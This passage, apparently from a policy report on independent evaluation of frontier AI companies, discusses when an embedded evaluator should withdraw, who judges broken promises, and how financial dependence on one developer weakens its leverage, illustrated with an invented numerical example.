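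None of the access contracts of autumn 2026 creates a third party like this. A campaign group with access to everything METR has seen at Anthropic would be hard to buy off, but Anthropic would probably either refuse to admit one or share less with METR. The most realistic version is a second evaluator that has no contract with the company, reads the first evaluator's full working papers under the same confidentiality rules, and may publish its disagreement. The first evaluator would need control of its own papers to share them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that excessive developer control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the evaluator's independence.

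### Conditions for withdrawing

If these safeguards fail, an outsider can still leave. Two digital rights groups had good reasons for leaving partnerships with technology companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation resigned in 2013 from the Global Network Initiative, which arranged independent assessments of how companies such as Google protected their users' privacy. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance, the foundation concluded that secrecy orders prevented the companies from speaking freely, and it no longer wanted its name on joint statements. Access Now left the Partnership on AI in 2020 because it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes.

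Both groups decided after the fact. It is better to set the conditions for withdrawal before the work starts, because each broken promise tends to look too small to justify leaving, and people who have spent a year building a relationship will want to give it one more chance. The table gives example conditions for an embedded evaluator.

| Condition | Private protest | If the company does not put it right |
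|---|---|---|
| The company withholds records that it agreed to share | Written complaint to the executive who signed the contract, with 10 working days to answer | State publicly what is missing; leave if it happens again |
| The company removes a finding that is outside the agreed categories | Written objection, with 5 working days to answer | Disclose the removal and leave |
| The company punishes an employee for an authorised conversation | Stop staff interviews and ask for an explanation | State publicly that interviews have stopped, then leave |
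| The company describes the work misleadingly | Ask for a correction within 2 working days | Publish a correction; suspend work if the company repeats the claim |
| Outside reviewers are harsher than the team on three reports in a row | Replace the team leader | Pause all work for that company |

The last condition concerns the evaluator's own behaviour, because a company can capture an evaluator without breaking any promise.

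Someone other than the embedded team should decide whether a condition has been met. A retired auditor with no access to the company, no friends there and no interest in working there would do. They need a fixed fee, a copy of the conditions, and a log of requests, refusals and cuts. They can't see confidential material, so every condition has to be something they can check without it, such as whether an answer arrived on time. The evaluator's board could overrule them but would have to publish its reasons.

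Following the steps in order gives the company a chance to fix an honest mistake and gives insiders who agree with the evaluator time to argue its case. But the evaluator can't wait for every deadline when its findings are dangerous. It should also secure its notes and agree in advance on what it may publish after leaving, or it will lose its evidence when it gives up its access.

Leaving punishes a company only if the company wants the evaluator to stay. If managers would be glad to see the evaluator go, it does more by staying and publishing what it can until they throw it out.

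### When the threat to leave stops being believable

A company has less to lose by breaking a promise if it doubts that the evaluator would leave. In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator's continued cooperation is worth 4 to a company that has promised to delay a release if the evaluator finds a serious flaw. The company would lose 2 by delaying.

In the first year, the evaluator spends $500,000 a month. Donors give 20% of this because the evaluator has access to the company, so leaving would cost it $100,000 a month. Replacing that money would take about 12 months, so the evaluator would need $1.2 million of its $3 million in savings. The company thinks there is a 90% chance that the evaluator would leave over a broken promise. It therefore expects to lose 0.9 × 4, or 3.6, if it breaks its promise. This is more than it would lose from the delay, so it keeps its word.

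By the third year, the evaluator has grown to spending $1 million a month, and 80% of that now depends on its access. Leaving would cost $9.6 million over 12 months, but the evaluator still has only $3 million, which would run out in less than four months. Most of its staff joined to do embedded work and would probably quit. The company can work this out, partly from the tax returns that US nonprofits have to publish, and now puts the chance of departure at 10%. It expects to lose only 0.4 by breaking its promise, so it releases the model on time, and the evaluator complains but stays.

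The evaluator lost its power because its growth depended on one company. Nobody bribed it, and its staff may be as sincere as they were in the first year. Refusing company money would not have helped, because donors were funding it for its access to the company.

The company will keep its promise as long as it thinks the chance of departure is above 50%, since half of 4 is 2. The evaluator can work towards this by keeping enough savings to survive leaving:

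*savings ≥ share of budget that depends on access × monthly spending × months needed to replace it*

In the third year it would need $9.6 million. Or it could keep its $3 million and reduce the dependent share to 25%, since 0.25 × $1 million × 12 is $3 million. It could do that by testing public models, working with a second developer, or asking donors to promise in writing that their grants will continue if it leaves. A donor who believes in independent evaluation gives up little by making this promise, and the evaluator can show it to the company.
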